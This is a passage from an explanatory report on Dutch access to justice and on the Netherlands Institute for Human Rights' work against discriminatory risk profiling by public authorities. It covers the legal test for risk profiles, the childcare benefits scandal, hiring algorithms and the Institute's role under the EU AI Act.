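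A team led by Lilian Marijnissen, a former leader of the Socialist Party, has been exploring a national network of this kind since August 2025. In its 2026 interim report, the team likewise concluded that finding the right help has become too complicated, especially for people without money or useful contacts.

### Digital access

In 2017, Eijkman expected that artificial intelligence could eventually make the law cheaper and easier to use, but warned that automated decisions could harm people. Her group has since concentrated on people whom digitalisation excludes. Lamkaddem leads its research on how people's digital skills affect their access to the legal system. She and Eijkman warned in the university magazine *Trajectum* that digitalisation and cuts to subsidised lawyers could together undermine equal access to legal help, according to Hogeschool Utrecht's summary of the article.

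The *regelrechter*, a simplified small-claims procedure that Dutch courts have offered since 2025, shows the difficulty. It is fairly cheap, and the judge hears both sides in person and tries to settle the case or rules quickly. But as the *Rechtstreeks* article points out, claimants first have to find the right website, follow seven steps, fill in an eight-page form and work out the court fee. They also have to say whether they want the ruling to be enforceable immediately, which requires some understanding of how appeals work. The Juridisch Loket can help people on low incomes with this if they manage to find it.

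The university has also tried giving the digital tool to the adviser, which has the advantage that the client does not need digital skills. *Focus on client needs*, an article Eijkman co-wrote, argues that front-line legal staff concentrate on the legal question and miss the problems behind it. In a related project, *Passende eerstelijns rechtshulp bij multiproblematiek*, Hogeschool Utrecht researchers developed a fixed set of questions to help staff at the Juridisch Loket decide whether to refer a client with several problems. The question set was still a prototype, which the Loket could build into a future digital intake system. The researchers thought staff would need training and management support to use it.

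## What did the Institute do about discriminatory profiling while she was vice-chair?

As vice-chair, Eijkman led the Institute's research and policy advice. In 2021 the Institute published a legal test for risk profiles. In 2022 it published an investigation into the childcare benefits scandal, though Eijkman may have left by then.

### How the Institute takes decisions

According to the Commissie van onderzoek, a vice-chair can represent the Institute when the chair is away but cannot decide its position alone. The members look for consensus, and if they need a vote, the majority decides. After two tied votes, the chair decides. Most members also oversee individual research projects, so another member may have been responsible for a particular report. The Institute's reports are therefore evidence of what the members agreed on, and only indirect evidence of what Eijkman thought.

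The members also set priorities together. In *Evaluatie College voor de Rechten van de Mens*, written for the government, Van Dijk, Dijkzeul and de Baaij (2025) evaluated the Institute's work from 2017 to 2022. When Eijkman arrived, one of the Institute's four themes was human rights at the local level, the subject she had mentioned on her appointment. At the end of 2019, the members chose two themes for 2020–2023: digitalisation and human rights, and gender equality and human rights. The work on digitalisation focused on equal treatment and legal protection.

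In a contribution to parliament's digital affairs committee (2022), the Institute warned that developers and users of AI systems still took too little account of the ban on discrimination, including indirect discrimination. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule looks neutral but particularly disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. In *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026), Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology gives the example of a 2022 interim ruling in which the Institute found that anti-cheating software for exams could indirectly discriminate by race if its face detection worked less well for people with dark skin.

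### Eijkman on hiring algorithms

Eijkman spoke about algorithms in an undated interview with Recruitment Tech, a Dutch website about recruitment software. As vice-chair, she presented a representative survey by the Institute of about 900 employers. One in ten, mainly larger employers, used algorithms to select or assess candidates, for example in online personality tests. One in six left selection to an outside company that might use such technology.

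She added that practically all of these employers used algorithms indirectly, because they advertised on sites such as Facebook and LinkedIn. This is a broad definition of use, but targeted advertising on such sites can hide a vacancy from certain groups. About three-quarters of the employers did not know that recruitment software or online advertising could discriminate. Eijkman thought employers were only just becoming aware of the technology's advantages and disadvantages, and that many still underestimated its role.

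In *Recruiter of computer?*, its guidance for employers, the Institute explained that they are liable when an algorithm discriminates, even if the discrimination is accidental or they don't know about it.

In the interview, Eijkman talks about hiring, not ethnic profiling by the police or other authorities. The Institute's main documents on ethnic profiling set out the Institute's position, which cannot be taken as hers.

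### A legal test for risk profiles

Early in 2021 the Institute called for more legal clarity about the role of ethnicity in risk profiles. The Interior Ministry then commissioned a framework for officials who design or use such profiles, according to the ministry's *Beslisnota reactie toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025). The Institute published the framework, *Discriminatie door risicoprofielen* ("Discrimination by risk profiles"), on 1 December 2021. It covers race and nationality, but not privacy or other rights, and sets out the legal minimum, which authorities are free to exceed.

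Officials have to answer these questions in order:

1. Does the profile treat people in comparable situations differently? It nearly always does, because its purpose is to select some people for checks and not others.
2. Does the difference relate to race or nationality, directly or indirectly? If not, this particular ban does not apply.
3. Does the profile directly use race in social protection, for example to check people on benefits? The General Equal Treatment Act allows this only in a few listed cases, and fraud control isn't one of them.
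4. Is race the only or decisive criterion, or does the profile target a single origin or nationality? Then no justification is possible.
5. Does the profile have a legitimate aim? Preventing crime or benefit fraud is enough, so most profiles pass.
6. Is the profile suitable for that aim, necessary and proportionate? Most of the difficult cases turn on this question.

In law, "race" covers skin colour, descent and national or ethnic origin, so a profile that selects people born abroad distinguishes by race. Nationality means citizenship, but it can stand in for origin, for instance when officials look for Dutch people with a second passport. Selecting by postcode, income or low literacy can also distinguish by race indirectly. To detect this, officials have to compare the people a profile selects with everyone it could have selected and see whether one group is overrepresented.

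When race or nationality is one criterion among several, an authority needs "very weighty reasons" to use it. It must prove that there is no reasonable alternative and be able to explain why it selected a particular person. The European Court of Human Rights rarely accepts such reasons, though judges give governments somewhat more leeway in social security, immigration and national security.

The Institute also warned officials about relying on past results. If they check one group more often, they will find more offenders in it, which seems to justify checking that group even more.

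### Two municipalities, two outcomes

The municipality of Utrecht wanted to find people on benefits who had undeclared assets abroad. Its profile selected recipients who were born outside the Netherlands and had spent more than 28 days abroad at least once in recent years. The profile matched 950 people. The municipality drew a random sample of 200, including 124 born in Turkey and 31 born in Morocco, and was able to investigate 169 of the 200.

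Because the profile used country of birth, it distinguished by race, and the municipality needed very weighty reasons to justify it. In 2018 the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for social security, accepted the municipality's reasons and ruled that the profile did not discriminate. It held that paying benefits only to those entitled to them was a legitimate aim, and that country of birth was relevant to where someone might own property. The profile was also based on time spent abroad and did not single out one country. Investigations abroad were complicated and expensive, which was a reason to target them. The tribunal considered the difference in treatment small, because the authorities almost continuously checked all recipients for assets within the Netherlands.

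In 2004 the municipality of Haarlem re-examined all 84 benefit recipients born in Somalia, selecting them only by birthplace. Both the district court and the Equal Treatment Commission, the Institute's predecessor, found that this was racial discrimination.

The Utrecht case is harder to reconcile with the Institute's approach. The tribunal tested the profile against the European Convention on Human Rights, which leaves some room for using origin. The Institute applies the stricter Equal Treatment Act to social protection and holds that origin may play no part there. The Utrecht profile would presumably have failed at the third question by that standard. A benefits official could therefore find both a ban on using origin and a court-approved example of its use in the same document.

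Abdul-Aliyeva and van Eijk (2023), two policy officers at Amnesty's Dutch section, observed a wider disagreement among experts, courts and regulators over how to apply the discrimination ban to risk profiles. They also disagreed about the kind of mixed profile on which Eijkman's 2010 article had been unclear.

The Institute had already commented on the border police's mixed profile. In *Etnisch profileren en de KMar uitspraak* (2021), a note for members of parliament, it discussed the lower court's decision to allow ethnicity as one criterion in border checks. It stressed that the ruling covered only checks for illegal residence and did not permit ethnic profiling elsewhere. It also thought the court should have explained better whether the benefits outweighed the harm to the people selected. The note names no author or speaker.

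### The government's response

The interior minister, Kajsa Ollongren, replied on 14 December 2021 in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*. She thanked the Institute and listed three practices that could never be justified: a profile aimed at one origin or nationality, a profile in which race was decisive, and any direct use of race in social protection. She noted that the third ban was stricter than the tribunal's case law.

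Members of parliament had been pressing for a complete ban on using race and nationality in risk profiles. Ollongren concluded that the framework did not require one. Authorities could still use criteria related to origin, but only in exceptional cases and after a strict test that they had to repeat over time. She promised to distribute the framework within the government, use it to review existing profiles, and arrange for the Institute to train officials.

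The minister described the law fairly, since the Institute had also written that such criteria were sometimes allowed. But the exception let each authority first judge for itself whether its own case qualified. In 2024 the Institute proposed a compulsory outside review to address this.

### The childcare benefits investigation

Dozens of parents affected by the childcare benefits scandal had complained to the Institute that the tax authority's benefits office had discriminated against them. To prepare for these cases, the Institute carried out a preliminary investigation, *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022). It covered 2014 to 2018 and came out on 15 September 2022, according to the Finance Ministry's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2022).

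Earlier inquiries had found signs of discrimination in the office's procedures. The Institute instead examined the effects of those procedures. According to its summary, it used a large amount of data to compare how often the office selected parents of foreign and Dutch origin for checks and how often it took further action against each group. It assessed the differences under equal treatment law.

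The office's methods had particularly affected people of foreign origin. They were eight times as likely to be suspected of fraud, according to the tax news site Nextens. The office also accused them of intent or gross negligence more quickly and more often, and more often entered them in its register of suspected fraud.

Because of these figures, the tax authority now had to prove in each parent's case that it had not discriminated, although the figures do not prove that the office discriminated against any particular parent. A single parent could hardly have produced this evidence, since it requires comparing thousands of files.

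### Should the Institute act as a court?

The columnist Paul Verburgt accepted the findings and thought they confirmed the "unprecedented injustice" of the scandal, but he objected to what the Institute would do with them. In *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen* ("This Institute must stop playing judge", 2022), he argued that it should stop ruling on individual complaints once it had dealt with the benefits cases.

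The Institute's rulings are not binding, and it cannot award compensation. Verburgt thought parents would go through a stressful procedure for little practical gain. The organisations they complained about had their names published and could not appeal. He also objected that the same members advised the government, argued publicly for human rights and ruled on complaints, so they might not look impartial even if they were fair.

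He acknowledged that the Institute did not side with every complainant. It found discrimination in 57 of its 157 rulings in 2021, and in 51 of 124 the year before.

His strongest point is about impartiality, which matters particularly here because the Institute both produced the general evidence and judged the individual cases. But his own account also explains that using one quantitative basis for all the complaints allowed the Institute to judge them consistently. The tax authority had promised to accept the rulings, so a parent who won would no longer have to argue over whether discrimination had occurred. Verburgt called this a "big plus", though it was only a first step towards compensation.

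The first rulings were also more careful than readers might infer from the headline figure. Jan-Peter Loof, who chaired the panel in three of the first four cases, discusses them in *'Toeslagenschandaal' en 'DUO-debacle'* (2024). In October 2023 and June 2024, the Institute found indirect but not direct discrimination. The office had selected these parents on neutral grounds, in two cases because it had received reports of fraud by their childcare providers.

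The Institute considered the selection itself justified, because a check only required parents to supply information. But it found the office's response to mistakes disproportionate. Small gaps in the paperwork could lead the office to stop the benefit and reclaim every advance payment, often €10,000 to €20,000. This policy affected parents of foreign origin far more often than others, which made it indirect discrimination.

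Loof also separates this from the office's risk-scoring algorithm, which did discriminate directly by giving people without Dutch nationality a higher score. Officials used the algorithm to choose which applications to check manually before paying an advance. In his view, Amnesty was right to call this ethnic profiling but wrong to suggest that it had caused the parents' financial ruin. He was defending rulings he had helped to make, but the distinction matters in practice because removing nationality from the algorithm would not have protected parents from the repayment demands.

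### Where the work stands now

The border police ruling of 2023 made part of the 2021 framework out of date. In *Risicoprofilering* (2024), a note for parliament, the Institute explained that the appeal court had read the ban on "decisive" use of race so broadly that almost any use of ethnicity could fall under it. The court left open a possible exception for helping potential victims of abuses such as human trafficking. Higher courts might not follow this reading, but the Institute thought that even then authorities could almost never justify using race. It recommended that authorities treat profiling by origin as forbidden, and that an outside body give a binding decision in cases of doubt.

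On 28 January 2025 the Institute replaced the framework with *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering* (2025). It revised the text because of new case law and research, and after talks with enforcement agencies. According to the interior minister's *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025), the aim was still to clarify what the discrimination ban requires and the minimum steps authorities must take.

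Indirect discrimination by algorithms remains harder to judge. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, checked whether students who received a grant for living away from home really did. Its profile gave higher risk scores to students in vocational education and to those who lived near their parents. An analysis that Loof cites found students with a non-European migration background were three times as likely to receive an unwarranted home visit. The education minister apologised for unintended discrimination in March 2024. Loof thought an apology was due for the invasion of privacy, but pointed out that nobody had yet tested whether the unequal effect was justified.

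The Institute asked Eindhoven University of Technology how far statistical methods can help with such questions. In the resulting study, published in January 2026, Weerts reviewed the research and interviewed 14 data professionals in the Dutch public and semi-public sector. One common measure, demographic parity, requires an algorithm to select the same proportion of each group. It can show that a profile selects one group twice as often as another, but not whether the authority has a good enough reason for the difference. Weerts concludes that such measures partly overlap with the legal test but can never replace a court's judgment of the context, including what happens to people after selection and whether they can object effectively.

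The Institute has also gained a formal role in supervising AI. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires member states to identify authorities that protect fundamental rights when organisations use AI. According to van Dijk and colleagues, the Institute was one of the Dutch authorities with this task as of May 2025 because it is both the national human rights institute and an equality body. The Institute had described its possible role to parliament in *Position Paper Grondrechtentoezicht AI* (2024), where it pointed to the childcare benefits scandal.
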